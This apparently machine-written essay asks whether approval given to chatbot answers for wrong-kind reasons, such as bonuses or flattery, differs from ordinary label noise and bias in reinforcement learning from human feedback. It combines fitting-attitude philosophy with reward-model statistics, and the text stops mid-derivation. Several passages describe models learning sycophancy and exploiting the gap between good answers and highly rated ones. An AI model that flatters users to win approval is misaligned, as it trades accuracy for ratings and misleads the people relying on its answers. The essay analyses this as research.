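# Whether approval given for the wrong kind of reason differs from ordinary label noise and bias

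## What a wrong-kind reason is, and how approval becomes training data

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human approval. People compare a model's answers, or press a thumbs-up button under one of them, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people approved of. This works only as far as approval tracks quality. People sometimes approve of a thing for what philosophers call a *wrong-kind reason*, a consideration that seems to favour approving of the thing but does not bear on whether it is good. A bribe is the stock example. Machine learning researchers already divide errors in approval into random noise and systematic bias, and it is not obvious that the philosophers' notion adds anything to this.

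Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give her, and the chatbot gets the period wrong. Two raters approve the answer. (A rater is anyone whose judgements of model outputs a developer uses as training data, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.) One works for a contractor that pays a bonus for every approval, and he approves the answer to collect it. The other is the tenant, who likes the answer because it opens by calling her question perceptive, and presses the thumbs-up. Neither the bonus nor the compliment has any bearing on the notice period, but the dataset now holds two approvals of a wrong answer, and the two entries look the same.

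The bonus is a simplified case. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report that companies often pay raters per example. This is a weaker incentive, since it tempts raters to cut corners but does not reward approval as such. The paper also says that cost pushes companies to collect free feedback from the users of their products, and the tenant is one of these unpaid raters.

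### Goodness as what it is fitting to approve of

The notion of a wrong-kind reason comes from a theory of goodness called the *fitting-attitude account*, which says that to be good is to be something it is fitting to approve of, desire or admire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace the account back at least to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that the good is "that which can be loved with a love that is correct". Brentano used "love" for favourable attitudes in general. He also extended the account to comparisons, holding that one thing is better than another when it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. This extension suits AI training, where most of the data are comparisons. The account's foremost defender was A. C. Ewing, who in 1947 defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude" and counted choice, liking, approval and admiration among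 the pro attitudes.

Nearly everything in the definition depends on what "fitting" means. Ewing distinguished it from moral obligation and later explained it in terms of reasons, saying that an attitude fits an object when the object itself justifies the attitude. He held that this justification comes from the object's concrete characteristics, not from a further quality of goodness. In the chatbot's case, an answer's accuracy and clarity make approval of it fitting, and the answer's goodness consists in approval being fitting. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon revived the idea in 1998 as the buck-passing account. On this version, as Gertken and Kiesewetter put it in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, for a thing to be valuable is for there to be sufficient reasons for any suitable person to value it.

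On a simpler view, the good is whatever people in fact approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* uses humour to show how this differs from the fitting-attitude account. On the simpler view, a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions. On the fitting-attitude account, it is funny if it merits amusement, so a whole audience of normal people in standard conditions can laugh at something that isn't funny. Both views tie value to human responses, so neither treats funniness like the shape of a tennis ball, which doesn't depend on us. If a good answer is just one that raters approve of in standard conditions, then enough approvals gathered in those conditions establish that an answer is good, but if a good answer is one that merits approval, even ten thousand approvals are only evidence that it is good, and may be poor evidence.

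W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that the account is circular, because admiring a thing already involves thinking it good. Ewing replied that people can admire a thing for its qualities without first judging it good. This reply seems to work better for amusement or admiration than for approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that approving of something may just be thinking it good, perhaps with some warmth added. The objection also applies to AI training, because a developer who asks a rater which of two answers is better is directly asking for a value judgement.

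### The demon who demands admiration

Incentives raise a different problem for the account. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen imagine an evil demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. His threat looks like a strong reason to admire him. The account says that being admirable is just being something that people have sufficient reason to admire, so it seems to imply that the demon is admirable. But his threat plainly does not make him admirable.

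In an earlier version of the case, described by Roger Crisp in 2000, a demon demands that you prefer a saucer of mud. One could reply that the reason to comply has to do only with the benefits of having the preference, not with the mud. To block this kind of reply, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had their demon demand admiration for himself, so that his readiness to punish is a real feature of what you are supposed to admire. The two raters differ in the same way. The bonus comes from outside the answer, as the threat comes from outside the mud, but the compliment is part of the answer. So requiring that reasons for approval come from the thing approved of is not enough to rule out flattery.

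The problem remains if the demon promises a reward instead of making a threat, which turns the case into a bribe. It also arises without demons. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good in itself may still have reason to value knowledge for its own sake, because people who pursue only pleasure tend to get less of it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who identified the problem before the demon paper gave it its present name, described a rich and generous but touchy friend who will stop giving you gifts if he suspects you of envy. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it has no bearing on whether his possessions are enviable. Wrong-kind reasons can therefore also count against a favourable attitude to something that deserves one. For example, a rater whose supervisor distrusts high approval rates has a reason of this kind to mark down a good answer.

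The natural repair is to count only reasons of the right kind. A *right-kind reason* favours approving of a thing by bearing on how good it is. This works as a description, but it is useless in a definition of "good" because it relies on the word being defined. Gertken and Kiesewetter call the repaired account uninformative, if not viciously circular. Its defenders need a way to separate the two kinds of reason without appealing to value, and finding one is known as the wrong-kind-reason problem. Gertken and Kiesewetter review five families of proposals and report that none is widely accepted. Some philosophers deny that the threat is a reason to admire the demon at all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves ended up doubting whether the problem can be solved.

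This is a problem for a definition, but it does not undermine the distinction itself. People who think that goodness exists independently of anyone's attitudes can agree that a bribe has no bearing on it. The demon case is obvious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains that most of the literature sticks to such cases. Its harder example is a comedy full of hilarious but vicious jokes. The viciousness is a feature of the jokes and perhaps a decisive reason not to laugh, but philosophers disagree over whether it also makes them less funny. Feedback on chatbots probably contains many cases that are more like the comedy than the demon. A warm tone may be part of what makes an answer to an anxious tenant good, or it may only make a bad answer more appealing.

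### From approval to a trained model

The training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers have added other techniques, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) it remains the basis for getting human values into AI systems. Casper and colleagues describe it as three steps, which developers usually repeat.

The developer first collects feedback. Raters see outputs from a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text, most often two at a time, and say which is better. Casper and colleagues write this as

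$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the example shown, $\mathcal{H}$ is the human, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $y_i$ is the feedback that results. They assume that the human has desires consistent with some reward function, that is, with some way of scoring outputs. The formula has no separate place for a bonus. Whoever uses it must treat the bonus as part of the noise, or as part of what the human wants, or else as something that the formula leaves out. The survey itself warns that this simple framework fails to reflect reality in several ways.

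Next, the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives each output a score meant to predict human approval. The standard assumption at this point is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If they are equal, the chance that A is chosen is 50%. A lead of one point for A raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over those choices.

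Suppose that a hundred raters compare the same two answers, and 73 of them prefer A. Taken alone, these choices give A a lead of about one point. Now suppose that 20 of the 73 chose A only because it flattered them and would otherwise have chosen B. Without the flattery, the split would be 53 to 47, and A's lead would be about 0.12. The fitting procedure uses only the choices, so it gives A a lead of about one point whatever the raters' reasons were.

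In the last step, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the score replaces the rater's judgement. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from approval rather than from a true measure of how desirable an output is, so a model can exploit the gap between what is good and what people rate well. They say the method can contribute to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, though they add that how much it contributes is unclear.

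The survey traces the method to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn a person's goals from her behaviour. This makes the method closer to the view that the good is what people approve of than to Brentano's view. Some recent critics object to it on these grounds. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes preference rankings as records of which output a person clicked in a particular context, and denies that they are a normative standard. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training rewards superficial formatting, perceived confidence and raters' biases "rather than normative ground truth". It cites Casper and colleagues, whose survey supports the claim that such distortions occur but doesn't show that approval consists of little else.

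### Noise, bias and the question between them

The statistical account needs four terms.

- A label is a recorded judgement, such as "A is better than B" or a thumbs-up.
- The true label is the judgement that would be correct.
- Random label noise consists of errors that do not favour any kind of output, and so tend to cancel as labels accumulate.
- Systematic bias consists of errors that favour outputs with a certain feature, and so remain however many labels the developer collects.

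A tired rater who sometimes hits the wrong key adds noise to feedback data. Raters who prefer longer answers, whether or not the extra length helps, add bias. Noise and bias are both departures from the true label, so part of the dispute is about what makes a label true. Feedback data has *wrong-kind contamination* when it includes approval explained by something other than the merit of the output. The question is whether such contamination is anything more than noise and bias.

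Few people seem to have debated this question in print, and brief searches found no published work that applies the term "wrong-kind reasons" to feedback data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes close. It asks what reasons people have for their preference judgements, and looks for them in evaluative concepts such as helpfulness. Taking a statistical approach, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, in *SEAL*, sort the features that a reward model may learn into desired "targets" and undesired "spoilers", which presupposes some view of what is worth desiring. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that work on reinforcement learning has been sidelining the philosophical literature, though *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites both papers on human feedback and *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), by the fitting-attitude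 theorist Elizabeth Anderson. The dispute has to draw on two literatures that rarely cite each other, and its three positions are partly reconstructions.

One position is that approval given for the wrong kind of reason adds only ordinary noise and bias to the training data. Approvals won by payment or flattery are bias if they favour some kind of output and noise if they don't, and once a statistician knows which, knowing the rater's motive adds nothing.

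Another is that fittingness determines which labels are errors. Noise and bias are departures from the true label, so measuring them requires first specifying what the true label is. On this view, which relies on the fitting-attitude account, the true label records the preference that it would be fitting to have, given the merits of the two outputs.

The remaining position is that incentives are reasons to report approval, not to approve. The bonus doesn't make the rater think any better of the wrong answer. He only says that he approves, so the error is in his report. This description fits the tenant less well, because she actually likes the answer.

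## The view that it is ordinary noise and bias

Someone who thinks that approval given for the wrong kind of reason is only noise and bias can argue mainly from the fact that the fitting procedure uses only the raters' choices.

### The argument from identical data

Suppose that A and B are two answers to the tenant's question, and that A is better by 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If all raters judged on merit, A would win about 69% of comparisons. (It would not win all of them, because the Bradley-Terry model treats even honest judgement as variable.) A's share could fall to 61% in several ways:

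- Every rater judges on merit, but slips of the finger reverse 20% of the choices.
- Only 60% of the raters judge on merit. The other 40% just want their fee, and they choose at random without reading.
- Every rater judges on merit and nobody slips, but A is really better by only 0.46.

Only the raters who are after their fee have the wrong kind of reason for their choices. But the choices between A and B have the same distribution in every case, so a developer who fits scores to them will get the same scores, apart from sampling variation. Slips and guesses would also produce matching distributions on every other pair of answers, because choosing at random 40% of the time reverses 20% of the labels.

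This can be put generally. Write $x$ for the item that a rater judges, which may be one answer or a pair, $\tilde{y}$ for the label that ends up in the dataset, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ for two sets of motives. Suppose that raters choose independently and that

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x, M_1) = P(\tilde{y} \mid x, M_2) \quad \text{for every item } x.$$

If two groups of raters have different motives but are equally likely to give each label to each item, their datasets have the same distribution, and so does anything a developer computes from them, including a reward model. Motives can affect training only by changing how likely each label is for each item, and statisticians already have a theory of such changes.

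The argument applies only while the two groups produce the same distribution of labels. If the contractor stops paying per label, the guessing may stop while the slips will continue, and the argument will then no longer apply. A developer may also have pay records and could use them to tell the groups apart, but pay is then another variable in her analysis, as the time of day might be.

A better objection is that a developer who wants to prevent errors has to know what causes them. Changing the pay scheme would reduce the guessing, and moving the buttons would reduce the slips. A defender of the statistical view can accept this and treat motives as evidence about how errors will be distributed and how to prevent them, just as it is useful to know that a thermometer reads high because it hangs in the sun. It doesn't follow that approval given for the wrong kind of reason is a separate kind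 of error.

Machine learning researchers mostly write as if this view were right. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) introduces noisy labels as deliberately corrupted by an adversary, then models them as random flips. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts deliberate label-flipping attacks under the same heading as the mistakes of non-experts. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) mentions coding mistakes, cases that are hard even for experts, and labels assigned by an imperfect algorithm. Approval given in return for a bribe could be included among any of these examples.

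### How statisticians sort label errors

The central quantity is the *flip rate*, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true one. Song and colleagues sort label errors into three classes by what the flip rate depends on.

**Uniform errors** have the same flip rate everywhere. The rater whose finger slips belongs here, and so does the rater who guesses.

**Label-dependent errors** occur at a rate that depends on an item's true label but on nothing else about the item. If a contractor pays a bonus for each approval, raters will approve many items whose true label is disapproval and disapprove few whose true label is approval.

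**Item-dependent errors** occur at a rate that depends on the item and possibly also on the true label. Flattery causes errors of this kind, because it affects only the labels of answers that flatter.

Other papers use different names for the kinds of label noise. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) distinguishes uniform, class-conditional and non-uniform noise, and *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise. The divisions are nearly the same, and none refers to the labeller's reasons. "Noise" in these names covers any label error, including what this report calls systematic bias.

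Label errors are common. Song and colleagues cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are corrupt. For human preferences between outputs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, without giving evidence for the range. The 20% in the example is at the top of that range.

All of these definitions take the true label as given. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from a "notional" distribution of clean labels. A flip rate of 20% means that 20% of labels differ from the clean ones, whatever those are.

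### Uniform errors and how to correct them

Take a hundred comparisons of A and B in which slips reverse 20% of the labels. Without the slips, 69 labels would favour A and 31 would favour B. The slips turn about 14 of the 69 into votes for B and about 6 of the 31 into votes for A, which leaves A with 61. If $p$ is A's share without errors and $p'$ its share with them, then

$$p' = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

For any flip rate $\rho$, the formula is $p' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)p$. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same expression for the preferences a language model learns from flipped comparisons when its training does not correct for the flips.

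A still wins, and would win for any flip rate below one half, but its lead shrinks. A share of 61% corresponds to a score gap of 0.46, down from 0.8. A's margin over an even split has fallen from 19 percentage points to about 11, or 0.6 times its original size. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels for the same confidence. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the same factor, $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the flip rate, for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. At a flip rate of 40% the factor is 25. Raters who guess to collect a fee therefore force the developer to buy more labels, but they don't change which answer comes out ahead.

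The developer can also undo the shrinkage. Training minimises a *loss*, a penalty $\ell(t, y)$ for giving an item the score $t$ when its label is $y$. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, let $\rho_{+1}$ be the chance that a true $+1$ turns into a $-1$, and let $\rho_{-1}$ be the chance of the reverse. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with

$$\tilde{\ell}(t, y) = \frac{(1 - \rho_{-y})\,\ell(t, y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t, -y)}{1 - \rho_{+1} - \rho_{-1}}.$$

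When both rates are 20%, this comes to $\tfrac{4}{3}$ of the penalty for the recorded label minus $\tfrac{1}{3}$ of the penalty for the opposite label. Suppose a true label favours A. It is recorded correctly 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time, so the penalty for A has an average weight of $0.8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} - 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, and the penalty for B has an average weight of $0.2 \times \tfrac{4}{3} - 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$. The corrected loss on the noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the true ones. With enough labels, the developer recovers A's 69% and its lead of 0.8.

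Chowdhury and colleagues extend this correction to comparisons, both for direct preference optimisation and for Bradley-Terry reward models. It has since appeared in textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which presents it as a standard tool. The formula accounts for how often labels are flipped but not why, so a developer who enters a flip rate of 20% gets the same correction whether the raters were tired or motivated by their fee.

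Whether uniform errors cancel out depends on the model that learns from them. Ghosh and colleagues report that minimising log loss, the usual loss for reward models, can give a worse classifier after uniform flips. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) explain that simple models, typically linear ones, can end up close to random guessing after mild uniform noise, while flexible models are robust if they have enough data. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues with 30% of the labels flipped, two standard methods did well as the dataset grew, but a third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed above the lowest achievable error rate of 7% however much data it had. A large neural network is flexible enough, but Song and colleagues warn that such networks can memorise flipped labels, which harms their performance on new cases.

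### Errors that depend on the true label

The bonus for approvals fits the label-dependent class well, at least in its simplest form. Suppose that raters give single answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, that the bonus leads them to approve 30% of the answers they would otherwise have rejected, and that they never reject an answer they would otherwise have approved. An answer that would have earned approval from a share $p$ of raters now gets it from

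$$p' = 0.3 + 0.7p.$$

The payment raises every answer's approval rate, and bad answers gain most, but the ranking of answers stays the same. The 50% cut-off becomes too lenient, because an answer that deserves approval from only 29% of raters now gets it from half of them. Natarajan and colleagues prove that errors of this class change the best verdict only by shifting the threshold in this way. The developer can correct the shift by requiring 65% approval instead of 50%, or by using the corrected loss with error rates of 0 and 30%. Payment for approving, the philosophers' stock example, is therefore one of the easier problems in the theory of label noise.

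This holds only if raters who want the bonus are equally willing to approve any bad answer. If they approve a plausible wrong answer but reject an absurd one, the errors depend on the item, and moving the threshold is no longer enough.

In comparisons, the true label records only whether the first or second answer is better. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that errors whose rate depends on the true label therefore reduce to errors at a uniform rate. Suppose raters favour the first answer, and so reverse 10% of labels when the first is better and 30% when the second is. If the developer shuffles the positions, this has the same effect on the reward model as flipping every label with 20% probability.

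Nishimori and colleagues illustrate label-dependent errors with a rater who always prefers GPT-4's outputs to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This example doesn't seem to fit their result, because the rater's errors depend on the item and favour GPT-4. Shuffling separates an answer from its position, but GPT-4's style stays with its answers, and a reward model can learn to score that style.

A developer has to know the flip rates to use any of these corrections. Patrini and colleagues say that practitioners can often estimate them by having part of the data carefully relabelled. They also show how to estimate them from the flawed labels alone, provided that each class has some items whose true label is certain. If raters get 20% of those items wrong, the estimated flip rate is 20%. This estimate was the weak point of the method in their experiments. It also assumes that raters err as often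 on those items as on others, but a paid rater who fears losing his job over an obvious mistake may be more careful with them.

### Errors that favour one answer

Now suppose that no rater slips or guesses, but B opens by calling the tenant's question perceptive, and this compliment raises B's score with raters by 1.2 on the same scale. A's lead of 0.8 becomes a deficit of 0.4, and A wins only 40% of comparisons.

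| How raters choose | A wins | A's apparent lead | Chance that A is ahead after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On merit | 69% | 0.80 | over 99.9% |
| On merit, with 20% uniform flips | 61% | 0.46 | about 99% |
| Swayed by B's flattery | 40% | −0.40 | about 2% |

A developer who responds to doubtful labels by buying more of them will become more confident in the wrong verdict. After ten labels, B has about a 63% chance of being ahead. After a hundred, the chance is about 97%. After a thousand, the chance that A is ahead is less than one in a billion.

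The argument from identical data applies here too. Suppose that B doesn't flatter anyone, but somebody bribes 42% of the raters to choose B whatever they think of it. The remaining 58% judge on merit and choose A 69% of the time, so A again wins 40% of all comparisons. The flattered raters do like B better, while the bribed ones only say they do, but the labels on this pair split the same way in both cases, so the scores are the same too.

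The distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons doesn't correspond to the distinction between bias and noise. Paying raters for each label, whatever it is, produced uniform errors that left A ahead, while bribing them to choose B produced a bias that put B ahead, yet both payments are wrong-kind reasons. Bias can also arise without a wrong-kind reason. Raters who sincerely believe that the law requires one month's notice when it requires two will systematically favour wrong answers. The statistical classification seems more useful than the philosophical one for predicting what a reward model will learn.

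### Errors that depend on the output but favour neither side

On the statistical view, errors can be correlated with the output without being bias. Raters who tire of reading, for example, may make more mistakes on long answers, sometimes approving a bad one and sometimes rejecting a good one. Their errors are correlated with length, but they don't favour long answers or short ones.

Menon and colleagues prove that errors like these leave the best classifier unchanged. The flip rate may vary from item to item in any way at all, as long as, for each item, it is the same for both true labels and below one half. The core of the proof is short. Write $\rho(x)$ for the flip rate on item $x$, and $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ for the share of labels in favour without and with errors. Then

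$$p'(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \bigl(1 - 2\rho(x)\bigr)\bigl(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

If $\rho(x)$ is below one half, the first factor on the right is positive, so $p'(x)$ and $p(x)$ lie on the same side of one half. The errors move every verdict towards an even split, some much more than others, but don't reverse any of them. If A and B are both long and the flip rate for such pairs is 35%, A still wins about 56% of the time.

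The limit of one half applies only when there are two possible labels. Wang and colleagues state the more general condition that, for any number of possible labels, the true label must remain the most common one for each item. If there are ten possible labels and 80% of the assigned labels are wrong at random, the true label still appears 20% of the time and each of the others about 9% of the time.

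Menon and colleagues also tested errors of this kind on real images. They took handwritten sixes and sevens, removed those hardest to tell apart, and flipped labels more often for more ambiguous digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, a simple linear method still classified about 94% of new images correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy was 69%. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but the task was easy and the researchers generated the errors themselves, so it doesn't show how human errors are distributed.

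What counts as bias, then, is that errors favour one side, and even this isn't always enough to change a verdict. Cannings and colleagues work out the exact condition for errors that depend on both the item and the true label. Let $\rho_A$ be the chance that a true label for A turns into one for B, and $\rho_B$ the chance of the reverse. If $p$ is A's share without errors and A deserves to win, it still wins as long as

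$$\rho_A - \rho_B < (2p - 1)(1 - \rho_A - \rho_B).$$

The left side measures how far the errors favour B. The right side is A's honest margin, reduced by the total amount of error. In the worked example, where $p$ is 69%, errors that only favour B must reverse more than about 28% of A's wins for B to come out ahead. The flattery worth 1.2 reverses 42% of them. A compliment worth 0.5 would have cut A's share to 57%, leaving A ahead.

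Close calls are much easier to overturn. If A were better by only 0.1, reversing 5% of its wins would be enough. Two-sided errors that would be harmless alone can also make it easier for one-sided errors, such as those caused by a bribe, to change the winner. If raters already reverse 20% of the labels in both directions, reversing about another 17% of A's wins is enough to make B win, instead of 28%.

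### What harmless errors do to reward gaps

The theorem of Menon and colleagues guarantees little beyond the majority verdict on each item. They show that when error rates vary by item, no threshold other than 50% still sorts items correctly. Suppose a developer trains only on pairs where at least 65% of raters agree. Without errors, 69% of raters would agree on A and B, and the pair would pass. If every label had a 20% chance of being flipped, agreement would drop to 61% and the pair would fail. The developer could compensate by lowering the threshold to 59%. But if the flip rate varies by pair, each pair needs its own threshold, and she would have to know that pair's flip rate to set it.

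The reward model's scores depend on the size of each answer's lead as well as on which answer the majority prefers. If 20% of labels are flipped uniformly, no answer can win more than about 80% of its comparisons, so its apparent lead can never exceed 1.39, however bad its rival is. A true lead of 5, such as a sound answer might have over a dangerous one, appears as 1.36, while A's lead of 0.8 over B appears as 0.46. The ratio between the two leads falls from about six to about three, so uncorrected flips make a dangerous answer look more like one with an ordinary flaw.

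This matters for the last step of training. Chowdhury and colleagues use the known result that the ideal outcome of this step multiplies a model's original odds of producing A over B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is 0.2, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 55 and a gap of 0.46 by about 10. The model still moves in the right direction, but much less far. (Training can also magnify one-sided errors, which raises problems of its own.)

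Nishimori and colleagues prove that training with a reward model improves the trained model if the reward model ranks all outputs correctly, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. It also requires the correct order across all outputs, and errors that vary from pair to pair can break that order even if they favour neither side.

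To see how, add a third answer, C, which is worse than B by 4. Suppose A and C are long and B is short. Raters judge carefully unless both answers are long, in which case they reverse 45% of the labels, whichever answer those labels favor. Collect a hundred comparisons of each pair. A beats B 69 times, as before, and B beats C about 98 times. A beats C only about 55 times, instead of the 99 or so expected from careful judging. The better answer still wins most of the comparisons in every pair. But a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, and when all pairs have equally many comparisons, the order of the scores follows the total number of wins. A has 124 wins and B has 129, so the reward model ranks B first.

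The theorem doesn't rule this out. Menon and colleagues note that their result may fail when the learner can choose only from a restricted set of functions, and giving each answer one score is such a restriction. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the order across items survives if errors concentrate on close calls. If the errors in the example had done so, A would have stayed in first place. But they come from raters who skim the long pair, even though the choice between A and C is easy.

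Raters' motives affect training only through the errors they cause, since raters with poor eyesight who made the same errors on the same pairs would produce the same scores. But to correct the scores, a developer would need to know how often raters pick the wrong response for each kind of pair, and knowing that they earn a fixed fee per comparison gives her a reason to suspect long pairs first.

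## The view that fittingness says which labels are errors

To calculate the flip rate, which is how often raters pick the wrong response, a developer must already know which response is right. The best argument for the philosophers' account starts from this requirement.

### The argument from the true label

Suppose 100 raters compare an accurate answer about the law, A, with a flattering but inaccurate one, B, and 40 choose A. If the right choice is whichever answer most people like, B is right and 40 labels are wrong, a flip rate of 40%. If the right choice is the accurate answer, the same labels have a flip rate of 60%.

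More labels of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. The formula for A's share of the votes, $p' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)p$, gives the same result if one replaces both $\rho$ and $p$ by their complements:

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,p = (1 - \rho) + \bigl(1 - 2(1 - \rho)\bigr)(1 - p).$$

So any votes that can be explained by A deserving to win can also be explained by B deserving to win and the raters making correspondingly more errors. Statisticians usually rule out one explanation by assuming that flip rates are below one half, which means that raters are right more often than not. Nobody can check this assumption without some idea of what makes a label right.

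On the fitting-attitude account, the true label records the approval that the outputs merit. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, explain how an attitude can set a standard for its objects. The standard for admiration might include humility and concern for others, and it is fitting to admire a person who has enough of these features, or a suitable weighted sum of them. The demon who threatens people into admiring him has hardly any of these features. The standard for approving of an answer about notice periods would presumably give weight to accuracy and clarity, but not to the rater's bonus.

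Machine learning researchers also use weighted sums, but with weights from a different source. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that the worth of a model's behaviour is

$$G = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega,$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is the extent to which the behaviour has the feature $\omega$, and $R_\omega$ is how much a particular person likes that feature. Take the earlier pair of answers, in which A was better by 0.8 and the compliment in B was worth 1.2 to raters. If the tenant simply likes compliments that much, B is worth 0.4 more than A by this formula, and her vote for B is correct. On the fitting-attitude account the compliment has a weight of zero, A is better by 0.8, and her vote is an error. One could reply that the tenant doesn't really care about compliments when she wants legal information. That may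 well be true, but whoever says so is no longer reading her values off what she likes. He is deciding which of her likings should count.

Equating the true label with merited approval needs some care, because an attitude can be fitting for one person and not for another. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, give the example of Lily, whose friend Iris is competing for a job with the better-qualified Basil. It is preferable that Basil gets the job, but they think it would not be fitting for Lily to prefer this. Fittingness also depends on timing, since a person who is still laughing heartily at a quip a month later is no longer fittingly amused, even though the quip is as amusing as it ever was. Similarly, a rater who marks a funny joke as not funny on her fiftieth reading gives a false label, even though her lack of amusement is fitting.

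So the true label has to be something like the preference that would be fitting for anyone, rather than the response that happens to fit this rater today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the natural way to define "better" on the account, and reports that no solution to cases like Lily's has gained wide acceptance. The difficulty is probably small when raters compare answers to a stranger's question, but it is larger when users rate answers about their own affairs.

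### A wrong reason is not a wrong label

People can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Achs and Na’aman distinguish a fitting response from one that a person also holds fittingly, that is, for the reasons that make it fitting. The distinction gives four combinations when applied to feedback.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-kind reason** | A rater approves an answer because it states the notice period correctly. | A rater approves a robot hand's movement because she believes, mistakenly, that the hand has grasped a ball. |
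| **Wrong-kind reason** | The tenant approves a correct answer because it calls her question perceptive. | A paid rater approves an answer with the wrong notice period to collect his bonus. |

Lang and Forré recount the robot hand as a real case from 2017. An AI was being trained to grasp a ball in a simulation, and raters judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Their reason was of the right kind, since grasping the ball was the point of the task, but it was based on a false belief. A reason of the right kind need not be a good one. Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, attributes a similar view to the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, for whom even a believer in astrology who trusts her horoscope may have a right-kind reason for her belief.

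The share of labels in a dataset contaminated by wrong-kind reasons can therefore differ from the flip rate, which is the share that are wrong. Suppose that 30 out of 100 raters choose whichever answer flatters them more, and that for 20 of the 30 this happens to be the better answer. If everyone else labels correctly, 30% of the labels are contaminated but only 10% are wrong.

The distinction also matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of wrong label can make another kind worse. Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to what the rater believed the AI had done. Suppose a rater values a grasp at 1 and a hand in front of the ball at 0, but mistakes the second for the first and gives it a 1. An ordinary learner assigns that 1 to putting the hand in front of the ball. A learner with a model of her beliefs can infer that she thought she saw a grasp, and assign the 1 to grasping.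 But the paid rater may know that the notice period is wrong, and crediting his approval to what he believed about the answer would then teach the model that people value wrong notice periods.

Discarding every approval given for a wrong-kind reason would be a mistake too. Heuer describes someone who admires a medical researcher because a knowledgeable friend has assured her the researcher's work is brilliant. The friend's assurance doesn't make the researcher admirable, so Heuer classes it as a wrong-kind reason on the fitting-attitude account, although she thinks the admiration is appropriate. A rater who approves a medical answer because a doctor vouched for it is in the same position, and her label is probably better than one based on her own impression.

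### When every label is correct

The four combinations show that a verdict can be right when the reason for it is wrong, and vice versa, but they don't yet show that this mismatch leaves a learner worse off. A hypothetical dataset can test this, one in which every label is correct and the better answer is always also the more flattering one.

Suppose the reward model gives each answer the score

$$r = w_m m + w_f f,$$

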